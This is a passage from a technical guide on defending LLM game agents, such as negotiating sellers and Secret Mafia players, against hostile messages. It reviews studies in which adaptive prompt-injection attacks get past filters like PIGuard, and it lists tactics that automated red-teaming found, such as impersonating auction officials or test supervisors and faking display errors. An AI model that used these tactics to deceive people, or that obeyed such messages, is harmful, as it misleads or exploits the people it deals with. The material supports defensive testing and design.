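| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 14 |
| Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 14 |
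| Protect AI (classifier) | 39 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39 | 0 | 71 | 46 |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72 | 26 | 94 | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 59 | 28 | 90 | 22 |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive one succeeded in 71 percent of cases. PIGuard and Protect AI also nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded 75 percent of the time. Spotlighting reduced that to 47 percent and PIGuard to 49 percent, so a marker or filter can help a model that is already fairly robust.

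Many of the successful messages presented the attacker's request as a routine step or a company policy, without telling the agent to ignore its instructions. This is close to impersonating an authority. Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter can't catch such text without raising many more false alarms.

A buyer that can send ten messages in a sale has fewer tries than most of these attacks needed, and it doesn't see the filter's scores. But it can practise on a copy of a public filter before the match, and in a tournament it may meet many agents that use that filter.

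Two 2026 studies ran adaptive attacks on newer models directly rather than on separate filters. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections succeeded against seven web-browsing agents in 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks. When the attacker could revise its message up to 64 times, the rate rose to 31 percent for Sonnet 5, 65 percent for GPT-5.5, and between 79 and 95 percent for the other five. Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded much more often than those that had to change something in an application (41 against 8 percent for Sonnet 5). If games are similar, a buyer may find it easier to make the seller disclose its cost than to make it accept a bad offer.

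*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66 percent with the full budget. Attackers did better when they could read the defending model's reasoning, which is another reason for game agents to keep their reasoning private.

Some developers have trained or tested their defences against adaptive attacks, with mixed results. *DataSentinel* (2025) trained a known-answer detector against an attacker that tries to evade it, and reported that the detector still worked. Nasr and colleagues then bypassed it in every case. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports few misses or false alarms for a language model that screens an agent's input, even under an adaptive attack. That test used the five best message templates from an automated search, a weaker attack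 than searching for a new message in each case.

Detectors still stop some attacks that would otherwise work. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge to attack an email assistant, detectors blocked many messages that had already made the model call the tool the attacker wanted. Nasr and colleagues call detectors limited but useful, because they stop unsophisticated attackers and are easy to add.

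Other defences rely less on reading the message and limit the agent's actions from outside the model, as an action validator does in a game. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such system, Progent. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for a standard attack. According to the paper, the adapted attack may have been weak.

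### Normal moves that look like attacks

None of these studies tested filters on bargaining or bluffing, where filtering is probably harder. Legitimate emails and web pages rarely contain orders for the program reading them, so a filter can treat orders as suspicious. In Secret Mafia, "vote for Player 3 or you're next" is an ordinary message, although it combines a command with a threat.

Filters tend to flag harmless text that contains suspicious words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a filter called Granite wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of harmless prompts with one such word and 10.6 percent of those with three. Qwen3Guard's false alarms rose from 0 to 3.5 percent, while LLaDA-Guard had none. The defences in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) raised false alarms on 5.7 percent of harmless documents, mostly ones with instruction-like language. Some of these test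 prompts were written to contain trigger words, but *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found the same tendency with prompts from public collections.

A filter can't tell whether a buyer is lying about having an offer of 50 from another shop. Blocking every doubtful claim would remove much of the game, and a judge that looks for manipulation in general would flag good play.

Narrower questions should work better. The judge could check whether the sender claims to be anyone other than a player, and whether the message mentions the agent's instructions, prompt or reply format. Honest players seldom do either. The judge would ignore ordinary threats and lies, which the agent has to handle through its strategy. It could still miss an order that reads like a normal request.

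### Errors over a whole game

Suppose 5 percent of messages are hostile, and a filter detects 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 10 percent of honest messages. Out of 1,000 messages, it would flag 45 of the 50 hostile ones and 95 of the 950 honest ones. About two thirds of its flags would be wrong, because honest messages are so much more common.

The errors also build up during a game. If an honest player sends ten messages and the errors are independent, the chance that the filter flags at least one is:

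1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

If each hostile message has a 10 percent chance of escaping detection and the errors are independent, an attacker who sends ten has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through. In practice, the errors won't be independent. An attacker who learns from failed attempts should do better than 65 percent, while one who repeats the same message gains little. False alarms will tend to affect the same honest players repeatedly, such as those who write bluntly.

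Reducing false alarms to 1 percent would cut the wrong flags to about 10 per 1,000 messages, and the share of honest games with a flag to 10 percent. However, it is difficult to keep the detection rate high at that setting. In *PromptShield* (2025), PromptGuard caught 22.8 percent of attacks while wrongly blocking about 3 percent of harmless inputs. With the same mix of messages, that would give about 11 correct flags and 28 wrong ones per 1,000 messages. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which presents a later version of PromptGuard, compares filters by how many attacks they catch at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. An owner can choose a filter the same way.

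Counting flags over the whole game helps more than judging each message alone. If the agent stops reading the channel after the third flag, an attacker has to succeed within its first three messages. With the original error rates, this lowers its chance of success from 65 to 27 percent, and only 7 percent of honest players who send ten messages would reach three flags. Pfister and colleagues found that ending a session after three flags stopped 75 percent of the Gandalf attacks that had escaped all their other defences, though it also interrupted more honest users.

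### Blocking, flagging or rewriting

Detecting a suspicious message and deciding what to do with it are separate problems. The response should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do.

Blocking is safest against injection, but it discards everything in the message. In the example sale this loses little, since the engine reports the buyer's offer separately and the seller can keep bargaining on price alone. In Secret Mafia, however, a blocked message might contain the accusation that decides the vote. An agent that announces each block helps the attacker learn the filter's limits, so it is better to continue without comment.

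Flagging passes the message on with a warning. A false alarm does less harm because the player model still has the full text, but the model also sees the full text of a hostile message that is correctly flagged. A flag is more useful as a record for the owner or organiser, who can read the message after the match, or as a count towards the three-flag limit.

Rewriting is a middle option between the two, and the owner can limit it to flagged messages. With the error rates above, the filter flags 140 of 1,000 messages, so summarising only those would save 860 model calls and keep the exact wording of most honest messages. The five hostile messages that the filter misses would still arrive unchanged.

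How a filter handles a threat can determine whether a sale happens. Suppose the buyer can get the item elsewhere for 50 and threatens to leave unless the seller beats that price. If the filter blocks the message, the seller may keep asking for 70 until the buyer leaves. The seller then earns 0, when it could have sold for 49 and earned 9. A summary that kept the price and the threat would have saved the sale.

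## Rules for accepting, conceding and trusting

The message "I can't go above 45" gets past both the parser and the screen, even if the buyer would pay 100, because it contains a price but no order. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a sample negotiation with this kind of lie. The buyer, a model trained to bargain, could spend up to $56 on an item that cost the seller $23.24. When the seller asked for $35, the buyer offered $30 and claimed it could go no higher. They settled at $30, so the seller kept $6.76 of a possible gain of $32.76, or about a fifth.

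A filter shouldn't block such bluffs, but the agent's owner can decide part of the response before any message arrives and put it in code that never reads the chat.

### What a higher floor costs

The seller's validator already refuses any price below its reservation value of 40. Capable models need this check too. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on TERMS-Bench, where an agent bargains over one price with a simulated opponent. Each agent was given its reservation value and had to stay within it. Seven models never broke their limit in 1,800 games, but Qwen3.6-Plus broke theirs in 2.1 percent of games and Grok 4.20 in 1.5 percent.

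A price floor at the seller's cost prevents a loss, but it doesn't stop a message from moving the price from 70 to 45. The owner could raise the floor, but would lose some sales. Suppose the seller meets many buyers whose values for the item are spread evenly between 40 and 160, so the average is still 100. Ordinary buyers pay up to the halfway point between the seller's cost and their own value, and leave if the seller wants more. Buyers who use false or threatening messages always get the price down to the floor, and leave only if the floor is above their value.

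| Floor | Ordinary buyers lost (percent) | Average profit, ordinary buyers | Average profit, buyers who use pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 45 | 8 | 29.8 | 4.8 |
| 55 | 25 | 28.1 | 13.1 |
| 70 | 50 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

If *h* is the share of buyers who use pressure and *f* is how far the floor lies above 40, the seller's average profit is:

profit = 30 × (1 − h) + h × f − f² / 120

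This is highest when f = 60 × h. If a fifth of buyers use pressure, the best floor is 52. The seller then earns 25.2 on average, compared with 24 at a floor of 40 and 30 if nobody used pressure. So the best floor recovers only 1.2 of the 6 that the hostile messages cost, and it turns away a fifth of the ordinary buyers to do it. (The example assumes stubborn ordinary buyers. If some would pay extra to a firm seller, a high floor would cost less.)

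A floor helps so little here because it is the same in every round. The seller could instead refuse 55 at the start, when there is still time to get more, and accept it near the end.

### A schedule for concessions

A concession schedule is a formula that sets the agent's price from the round number. For a ten-round sale in which the seller starts near 80 and is willing to go down to 60, it could be:

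price in round t = 80 − 20 × (t / 10)^(1/β)

The number β controls how quickly the seller lowers its price. With β = 1 the price drops by 2 each round and is 70 in round five. With β = 0.5 the price in round five is still 75, and with β = 2 it is about 66. The seller accepts any offer at or above the formula's price for that round. The formula doesn't use the buyer's messages, so a threat in round three changes nothing. A buyer can get the price down to 60 just by waiting, but not to 45.

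Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, tested schedules like this for freight brokers, who pay trucking companies to carry loads and want a low rate. They ran each strategy through 21,000 simulated negotiations with five types of scripted trucker. In the table, "savings" is the average share of its price range that the broker kept in negotiations that ended in a deal.

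| Broker's schedule | Deals (percent) | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Firm (β = 0.6) | 66.0 | 0.722 |
| Steady (β = 1) | 68.4 | 0.691 |
| Quick to concede (β = 2) | 72.3 | 0.636 |
| β set by the size of the price range | 65.1 | 0.690 |

Firmer schedules got better prices but closed fewer deals. If a failed negotiation counts as zero savings, the first three schedules score about 0.48, 0.47 and 0.46, and the fourth, which Nguyen and colleagues designed, comes last at 0.45. Its main advantage is that it never takes back an offer when the broker's pricing system changes the target mid-negotiation, whereas the three fixed schedules sometimes did. A real broker also loses money when a load goes uncarried, so quick concessions may be worth more than they appear here.

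Ignoring messages can lose deals with opponents who really will leave. The "hardliner" truckers barely moved from their first price and walked away after round eight if the broker hadn't moved most of the way to it. Brokers on the firm and steady schedules made no deals with them, and those on the quick schedule made a deal in 10.8 percent of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues also let a language model, GPT-OSS 20B, set the broker's prices. It closed 33 percent of negotiations with hardliners, compared with 4 percent for their formula in the same test. But it paid more in the deals it made and took back an offer 2.6 times per negotiation on average. Across all truckers, with failed deals counted as zero, the model and the formula did equally well.

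That model is small by 2026 standards, and stronger models seem to beat simple formulas. In TERMS-Bench, three agents that always conceded a fixed share of the distance to their limit captured 27 to 39 percent of the available gain, while twelve of the thirteen language models captured 52 to 69 percent. An owner with a strong model would therefore do better to have code use the schedule to set the lowest acceptable price for each round, and leave the model free to ask for more.

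Nguyen and colleagues say their design defends against prompt injection because the pricing formula never processes the truckers' messages. This follows from the design, but they didn't test it with hostile messages. The protection also depends on the formula's other inputs, such as the broker's target price, which only the broker's own pricing system can change.

### Prompts that tell the agent when to give in

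It is easier to put the schedule in the prompt, as Cosentino and colleagues did in their car-buying experiments. In each turn, the agent's program added an instruction that depended on the turn number. From turn 16, if there was a standing offer, the agent was told to move towards a deal and that any deal above its reservation value was better than none. From turn 31, it was told that this was the final round and that it should accept any offer above its reservation value.

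Cosentino and colleagues set each side's reservation value to that of the worst contract that side could sign. Nearly every permitted contract was better than that, so the late instruction amounted to accepting almost anything.

A stalling opponent could profit from this without lying. In the example sale, the buyer would offer 41 in the first round, reply politely to every counter-offer, and repeat 41 until the seller followed its prompt's instruction to accept. The buyer would then earn 59 instead of 30, and the seller 1 instead of 30. The buyer risks little by stalling, except that the seller may leave first.

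Accepting 41 can be right in a true last round, as in the ultimatum game. The weakness is that the seller is predictable and that its turn count may not match the game's real deadline. If the game continues after turn 31, the seller has given up its remaining rounds for nothing. Nguyen and colleagues wrote a less dangerous prompt for their model broker. They also told the model to concede faster near the deadline, but in the last rounds they told it to accept any rate up to its target, which was halfway between its lowest and highest rates.

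The owner could set a higher minimum for the last round, say 55. Against a stalling buyer, accepting 41 earns 1, while holding out for 55 earns 15 if the buyer agrees and 0 otherwise. Holding out earns more on average if more than one stalling buyer in fifteen would pay 55. The buyer has to expect the seller to refuse a lower final offer, so the rule works best in a tournament where opponents meet the seller repeatedly, or where the seller announces its minimum early.

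Cosentino and colleagues gave both sides the same turn instructions, so their results show how the agents conceded in ordinary play, not against a stalling opponent. On a scale where 0 is the reservation value and 1 the ideal contract, buyers averaged 0.65 and sellers 0.45 when neither knew the other's priorities. When only the sellers were told what the other side wanted, the buyers' average rose to 0.72 and the sellers' fell to 0.40. The sellers apparently used the information to please the buyers.

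When the two sides wanted different options, such as the warranty or interior, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers were instructed not to give away things they wanted without getting something back, but those who gave up their preferred model or interior didn't get a higher price in return.

Telling the agents to reach a deal didn't reliably produce one either. Between 12 and 22 percent of negotiations failed, depending on who had information, though some may have failed because the agents couldn't find terms that both could accept. Even so, a rule for conceding that matters to the owner belongs in code, so that it applies even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

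### Choosing the move before writing the reply

The simulated opponent in TERMS-Bench is a useful model for an agent because it settles its move before it writes anything. It works in this order:

1. It compares the agent's offer with its own private limit. If the offer is worse than the limit, it can't accept.
2. If the offer is acceptable, it accepts with a probability that rises with the quality of the offer, its own urgency and the approach of the deadline.
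3. If it doesn't accept and doesn't leave, it makes a counter-offer by moving part of the way from its last price towards its limit. It never goes past the limit or takes back a concession.
4. It then draws a tone and a posture, such as negative and pressing, and a language model (GPT-5.2) writes a message to match.

The formulas use the agent's earlier prices but none of its words, and the message in step 4 can't change the price. An attacker therefore couldn't get a better deal from this opponent by changing the wording of its messages. Zhang and colleagues built the opponent to make failures easy to trace, not as a defence.

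An agent can't sway the simulator with words, but it can get good deals by bargaining well. Claude Opus 4.6 took about 70 percent of the available gain in the deals it reached. The simulator's counter-offers always move towards its limit, and they tend to move faster when the agent has conceded little, so a patient agent does well. An owner should copy the order of the steps but find a better formula.

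The seller could use this order as follows, with the schedule from 80 down to 60 as its limit:

```
each turn:
    get round, offers and chat from the engine
    lowest = schedule(round)
    move = model(owner's rules, round, offers)      # no chat
    if move accepts or asks for less than lowest:
        if standing offer >= lowest: move = "[accept]"
        else: move = "[offer lowest]"
    submit(move)
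    send(model(move, chat))          # writes the message only
```

The last call needs the seller's asking price but not the seller's cost of 40. The cost is left out of the prompt, so a buyer who takes over the call can't extract it. The buyer might still get the model to write that the seller accepts 45, but the engine ignores that sentence because it reads the move from a separate field.

The seller may lose very little by choosing its price without reading the chat. In TERMS-Bench, all thirteen models earned less when the opponent's tone matched its real attitude than when its messages were non-committal, by 0.9 to 6.3 percent of the available gain. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and pressing messages made them play badly. Most models did worst against the adversarial opponent, but that opponent also bargained harder, so its wording can't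 fully explain the result.

In a cleaner comparison, Zhang and colleagues removed the opponent's sentences but kept its bargaining rules unchanged. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, did as well or better without the sentences against five of the six types of opponent. The exception was a type whose tone and posture revealed nothing.

However, the simulator's messages contained little that a seller needed to know. When a buyer states part of the offer in words, such as a delivery date, this design has the same gap as a parser.

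### Leaving and resigning

The example seller's grammar has no move for leaving, but a seller with a second buyer willing to pay 60 needs one, so that it can walk away from a buyer who never offers more than 45. The model's wish to leave shouldn't be enough to trigger this move. The code could also require conditions that an insult or a threat can't satisfy, such as that more than half the rounds have passed and the best offer is below 60. It can check both from the engine's data. Similarly, the TERMS-Bench simulator can walk away only in the second half of the game, and only if the current offer is worse than its limit. For a board game, the condition for resigning could be a hopeless score or position.

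This rule also helps when a model gives up too easily even though no one is attacking it. In one TERMS-Bench game, GPT-4o-mini was selling an item for which it could accept as little as 30.9, and the buyer would have paid up to 51.6. It asked for 90, received one counter-offer and ended the talks. GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in 52 percent of the games where one was possible, while each of the other models did so in at least 95 percent.

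### Trusting other players' promises

In a game with several players who need to cooperate, an agent can't choose its move from prices alone. It has to decide how much a promise is worth. Suppose five players each choose between a joint project and a safe move. The project pays everyone 4 if all five join, but a player who joins gets 0 if anyone else stays out. The safe move always pays 3. If each of the other four keeps its promise to join with probability *p*, independently of the others, joining pays better when:

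4 × p⁴ > 3, so p > 0.93

If the other four players act independently and each is 90 percent reliable, the chance that all four join is only 66 percent, and joining earns 2.6 on average. If the four always act alike, a reliability of 75 percent is enough to justify joining.

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, studied what happens when one player lies in such a game. Four players hunt for five rounds. If all four choose the stag, each earns 10. A player who chooses the hare always earns 3, and one who chooses the stag earns 0 if anyone else chooses the hare. Before each round, every player sends one word to the others. The experiments covered 720 games and six models (Mixtral, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four at a time in the main tests. The deceiver was a script that always sent "stag" and then chose the hare.

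Without a deceiver, all four players cooperated in 77 percent of rounds. With one deceiver, they never could, because the stag requires all four players and one always refuses. The other three chose the stag 98 percent of the time in the first round, and still did 43 percent of the time in the second, after seeing the betrayal.

Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 usually switched to the hare for good, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 usually kept returning to the stag. The models that switched earned 2.42 per round, and those that kept returning to the stag earned 0.45. In one game, Qwen2.5 chose the stag in the fifth round after four failures, reasoning that the repeated cooperative words might indicate growing trust.

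El Mir and colleagues compare the deceiver's word, "stag", to a prompt injection. But the word contains no order and no false claim about who is speaking, so it is better described as cheap talk that turned out to be false. A filter that blocked it would also block every honest promise. A payoff-seeking player would have little reason to copy the deceiver in a game with honest partners, since the deceiver earned 3 a round when it could have earned 10 by cooperating. In a tournament that ranks players against one another, though, earning 3 to a partner's 0 may be a good result.

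In another version, the deceiver chose the hare only half the time. If the other three had always chosen the stag, they would have averaged 5 per round, more than the 3 from the hare. Instead, their cooperation fell from 97 percent in the first round to 48 percent in the last, and they averaged 2.37. They should have kept choosing the stag here, though they were wrong to keep choosing it with the deceiver that always lied. An agent therefore needs to estimate how often each player keeps its word, since "never forgive" would fail in the first case and "always cooperate" in the second.

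Code can estimate each player's reliability from the engine's record of words and actions. With these payoffs, choosing the stag is worthwhile only if the probability that all the others will choose it exceeds 30 percent, which requires about 67 percent reliability from each of three other players. A liar can't raise its estimated reliability by repeating its promise, because only its actions count.

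El Mir and colleagues also varied who could see whose messages. Normally every player saw every message. In a ring, each player saw only its two neighbours' messages. In a star, one player in the centre saw all the messages, and the others saw only the centre's. The table shows how often all four players cooperated when the game had no deceiver.

| Structure | Players told about the limits (percent) | Players not told (percent) |
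|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everything | 70 | 100 |
| Ring | 5 | 100 |
| Star | 0 | 80 |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the agents stopped cooperating because they worried about messages they couldn't see, not because they had less information. But the prompts that told players about the limits also asked them to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The other prompts didn't ask this or mention the number of players. The question alone might have caused much of the drop in cooperation. Either way, an opponent might be able to create the same doubt by hinting at private messages between other players, though the experiments didn't test this.

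When a star network included a deceiver, the honest players chose the stag 13 percent of the time if the deceiver was in the centre and 28 percent if it wasn't, compared with 50 percent when everyone saw everything.

A cautious trust rule can make an agent miss worthwhile cooperation, just as a high price floor can make it miss worthwhile deals. A common estimate of reliability from a short record is the number of promises kept plus one, divided by the number of rounds plus two. By this formula, a player needs 13 kept promises in a row to count as 93 percent reliable, which is longer than many games last. An agent that starts without any trust would never join the five-player project, so its owner has to choose a starting estimate, which can be based on the payoffs. In the five-player game, an agent loses 1 by playing safe when the others would have joined and 3 by joining wrongly, so needless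 suspicion does little harm. In the stag hunt, it loses 7 by playing safe needlessly and 3 by trusting wrongly, so it should begin by trusting and adjust its estimate as the record grows.

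## Testing an agent against hostile messages

A price floor, a filter or a cautious trust rule protects a seller agent from some opponents but costs it money with others. To find out whether the defence is worth that money, the owner has to run the same games with and without hostile messages, each time with and without the defence.

### Four sets of games

Suppose the owner tests a filter and gets these average payoffs for the seller (the numbers are made up):

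| Seller agent | Ordinary buyer | Same buyer with hostile messages |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30 | 24 |
| Filter | 28.2 | 28 |

Hostile messages lowered the unprotected seller's payoff by 6 and the protected seller's by only 0.2. But the filter also lowered the payoff against ordinary buyers by 1.8, perhaps because it blocked honest messages and some of those buyers left. An owner who tested only the protected seller would miss this loss. The filter raises the seller's payoff by 4 in each game with a hostile buyer and lowers it by 1.8 in each game with an ordinary one, so it is worth having only if more than 31 percent of buyers are hostile.

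The owner can keep the buyer's bargaining the same in both columns by having code choose its offers and a language model write its messages. If one model does both, prompting it to be ruthless may also change its offers, and the test can't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the offers. But a scripted buyer can't exploit a secret the seller reveals, so the owner has to measure disclosure separately or give the script a rule for using what it learns.

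The owner also needs to check that the attacker carries out its attacks. In the scheduling test by Smith and colleagues, two Claude models almost never made threats, even when prompted to. A target tested only against those models would have seemed immune to threats, although it had received almost none.

Seats and roles also have to match across sets of games. In the sale, the player who makes the final offer has an advantage, so the seller should make it equally often in every set. Roles matter more in Secret Mafia. *MINDGAMES* reports that agents won more often as mafia than in the other roles. One team's agent won 60 percent of its games on the villagers' side and roughly 90 percent as mafia. If it plays mafia in a third of its games, as the rules imply, it wins about 70 percent overall. If it plays mafia in half of them, it wins about 75 percent, and that five-point difference could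 hide a real loss from hostile messages.

The competition's organisers now offer a fixed test, MG-Ref, that avoids this problem. A new agent plays 198 games against reference agents, which are strong entrants from 2025 that rarely broke the rules. The 96 Secret Mafia games balance the agent's seats and give it each role in the game's normal proportions. The test has no hostile condition, but an agent's owner could add one by replaying the schedule with hostile text attached to the reference agents' public messages.

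### What to record

| Measure | How to count it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff lost | Average over all games, with 0 for no deal | Averaging only completed sales |
| Invalid moves | Replies that failed before any retry or fallback move | Counting only the errors that the engine reports |
| Forfeits | Games that ended early, listed by the player at fault | Treating the opponent's forfeit as a successful defence |
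| Secrets revealed | How accurately the buyer can guess the seller's cost | Searching the messages for the exact number |
| Harm to honest opponents | Their payoffs, deals and blocked messages, with and without the defence | Looking only at the agent's own payoff |

Leaving out failed negotiations can make an attack look less harmful than it was. If an item costs the seller 40, and hostile messages lower the average price of completed sales from 70 to 64 and make a tenth of negotiations fail, the seller's average payoff falls from 30 to 21.6. That is a loss of 8.4, but counting only completed sales would show a loss of 6.

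Disclosures are hard to count by reading messages, because a seller can reveal its cost in words, in code or through a hint. The owner can instead draw a new cost at random for each game, say between 30 and 50, and ask the buyer's model to guess it afterwards. The guesses will be somewhat better than chance even in ordinary games, since every offer reveals a little about the cost. If they are more accurate in games where the buyer sends hostile messages, the seller is leaking its cost in some form.

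Honest opponents need their own row because a defence can harm them without lowering the agent's payoff. If a filter drops a buyer's request for delivery by Friday, the sale may still go through at 70, and the seller's payoff will look normal.

### How many games

Suppose the owner plays 200 games in each condition. The seller's average price is 70 without hostile messages and 64 with them, and prices in both conditions have a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary between games) of 15. Then:

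loss = 70 − 64 = 6

standard error = √(15²/200 + 15²/200) = 1.5

95% interval = 6 ± 1.96 × 1.5, or about 3.1 to 8.9

The interval is the range of true losses that fit the data reasonably well. It doesn't include 0, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the lower price. But the owner can't tell whether the messages lowered the price by 4 or by 8.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues used 20 games per condition. With that many, the same averages would give an interval from −3.3 to 15.3, which includes zero, so the messages might have had no effect. Detecting a small effect takes far more games. If payoffs vary as much as prices do, the owner would need about 1,100 games per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 1.8 loss that the filter caused with ordinary buyers. The harm a defence does to honest play is therefore easier to miss than the harm it prevents. Detecting a fall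 in win rate from 50 to 40 percent also takes many games, about 385 per condition.

Pairing the games gives a more precise estimate from the same number of games. The owner plays each hostile game from the same starting position as an ordinary one, with the same values, seat and first offer, and analyses the difference in price within each pair. If the prices in each pair have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for 200 pairs narrows to between 3.9 and 8.1.

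Two hundred games with one hostile message measure that message's effect very well but give little information about other messages. Forty messages with five games each would be more informative, although the owner should then calculate the interval from the 40 averages, and it will probably be wider. If the owner tests ten messages separately and none has any effect, there is still a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten intervals will exclude 0 by chance.

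### An opponent that learns

The owner can easily rerun a fixed set of hostile messages after every change to the model or the prompt. But a fixed set tests only attacks that somebody has already written, and filters that did well on such sets have failed against attackers that adapt. The owner therefore also needs to test the agent against an opponent that searches for its particular weaknesses, and should report the results of those tests separately.

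Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, built such an opponent for bargaining games. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) The attacker was GPT-5.2, starting from a plain prompt to maximise its own payoff. In each of five rounds, a search program wrote three variants of each attacker prompt, played them against the target and kept the four that earned the most. The variants changed how the attacker talked but not the format of its moves. The program had no list of known attacks, and no judge graded the messages. Its only feedback was the attacker's average profit, so it would keep a lie, a forged notice or an ordinary bargaining trick equally readily.

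This suits a game better than scoring messages for hostility, because a real opponent also cares only about profit. The two players could exchange messages and moves for up to ten turns in four games:

- In ultimatum bargaining, they split 100. Each has a private cost of 30, so an even split earns each of them 20, and no deal earns them 0.
- In a first-price auction, both value the item at 30. The higher sealed bid wins, and the winner pays what it bid.
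- In a bilateral trade, the attacker buys an item that it values at 80 from a target whose cost is 40.
- In a provision-point game, a project worth 70 to each player goes ahead if their secret contributions add up to at least 100. Otherwise they get their money back.

Wang and colleagues ran the search against six target models, then played 20 new games with the original attacker and 20 with the best one found. The new games matter because a search picks winners partly by luck. If 60 equally good prompts each played ten games, and game results had a standard deviation of 15, the best prompt would appear to beat the true average by about 11.

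The table gives the attacker's average profit across the six targets, then its results after the search against the target that lost the most to it and the one that resisted it best.

| Game | Before search | After search | Most exploited target | Least exploited target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | 21.1 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 39.1 |
| First-price auction | 9.1 | 24.2 | 29.2 | 16.8 |
| Bilateral trade | 23.6 | 46.7 | 60.3 | 36.8 |
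| Provision-point game | 17.5 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 30.0 |

The attacker's profit rose in all 24 combinations of game and target. GPT-OSS-120B was the most exploited target in every game. It accepted 5 of the 100 in every ultimatum game, losing 25 each time, when it would have lost nothing by refusing. In the trade, it sold the item for about 20 on average, half what the item cost it. In the provision-point game, the attacker paid nothing and still earned the full 70.

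In every game except the auction, the two players can earn at most 40 between them, so an attacker that averages more than 40 must be making the target lose money. This happened to five of the six sellers in the trade game. An action validator that refused any price below cost would have prevented those losses, but the targets relied on their prompts instead. Even with the validator, the attacker could still have taken nearly all of the 40. The validator also wouldn't help in the auction, where the target's mistake is to bid too little.

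GPT-5.2 seems to have done fairly well as a target in the ultimatum game, where the attacker averaged 39.1. But the target averaged −13.1, and each deal pays the two players 40 in total. If both averages come from the same 20 games, they reached a deal in only 13. GPT-5.2 refused in the other seven and lost about 20 in each deal it accepted. Its attacker's results varied so much that the increase of 18.85 could plausibly be anything from about 5 to 33. (The paper labels its intervals as intervals for the increase, but they surround the attacker's average profit after the search.)

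### The tactics that emerged

The prompts found by the search made the attacker probe for the target's lowest price, open with extreme offers, invent limits on its budget and claim that time was short. In one auction, it suggested both players bid around 15, then bid 20 itself. It also posed as an auction official who had restricted bids to very low numbers, and as a test supervisor who would mark the seller down for haggling. In some ultimatum games, it claimed the display had swapped the two players' shares, to make a terrible offer look generous.

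Wang and colleagues emphasise that the attacker relied mainly on negotiation tactics rather than prompt injection, but their examples make this less clear. They used a language model to label 21 groups of messages, and about half of the groups involve an order to override instructions or a false claim of authority. They don't say how common each group was, so most messages may still have used ordinary bargaining tactics. Several groups looked harmless, including one that proposed an even split. An owner who reads only the suspicious-looking messages after such a test would miss some of the damaging ones.

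Wang and colleagues excluded every game in which a player's reply contained no valid move, because they wanted to study manipulation in games that followed the rules. Their experiment therefore would not have counted an attack that benefits from making the target reply without a valid move, as is possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A test for a real game should keep those games and score them as the game engine would.

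### Adding the lessons to the prompt

The same games can be used to build a defence. Wang and colleagues selected games in which the target had lost money or the attacker had won an auction for almost nothing. They gave the records to the target model, which summarised its mistakes as a short list of rules, and they put the list at the start of its prompt. The model itself did not change. The table shows the target's average profit in the ultimatum game against the same attacker.

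| Target | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |

The rules improved every target's result, by 8.1 to 32. The targets' average profit became positive in the trade and the provision-point game, and the attacker no longer won auctions with bids of 5 or less.

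That is a large gain, but it doesn't undo the harm. Before the search, the attacker earned 20 to 22 in the ultimatum game, so the targets earned about 18 to 20 if all those games ended in a deal. Even with the rules, no target earned half of that. The remaining shortfall could come from accepting bad deals or from refusing too many offers. The averages don't show which, and the two problems need opposite corrections.

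These figures come from games against the attacker that had produced the lessons. A harder test is to search for attackers again with the rules in place. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the improved targets still did well against most attackers found this way, while a minority needed more rounds of attack and correction. They give no figures for this, so the table shows how well the rules stop a known attacker, not how well they would work in a tournament full of new ones.

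They also do not report how the improved agents played against honest opponents. A rule against accepting quick offers, for example, could make an agent miss good deals. An owner who copies the method should set aside some games for the final test, repeat the search after each change, and then play the ordinary buyer again to see how much the new rules hurt the agent's results.

The search for attacks also has to match what the agent's real opponents could do. Wang's attacker could replay the same target many times, which is realistic if anyone can practise against the agent but too generous if a real opponent would get only one encounter. Reporting the number of attempts and the attacker's model lets readers judge how realistic the test was. Surviving 60 prompts from a weak attacker is little evidence that an agent is robust.

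### When a win rate misleads

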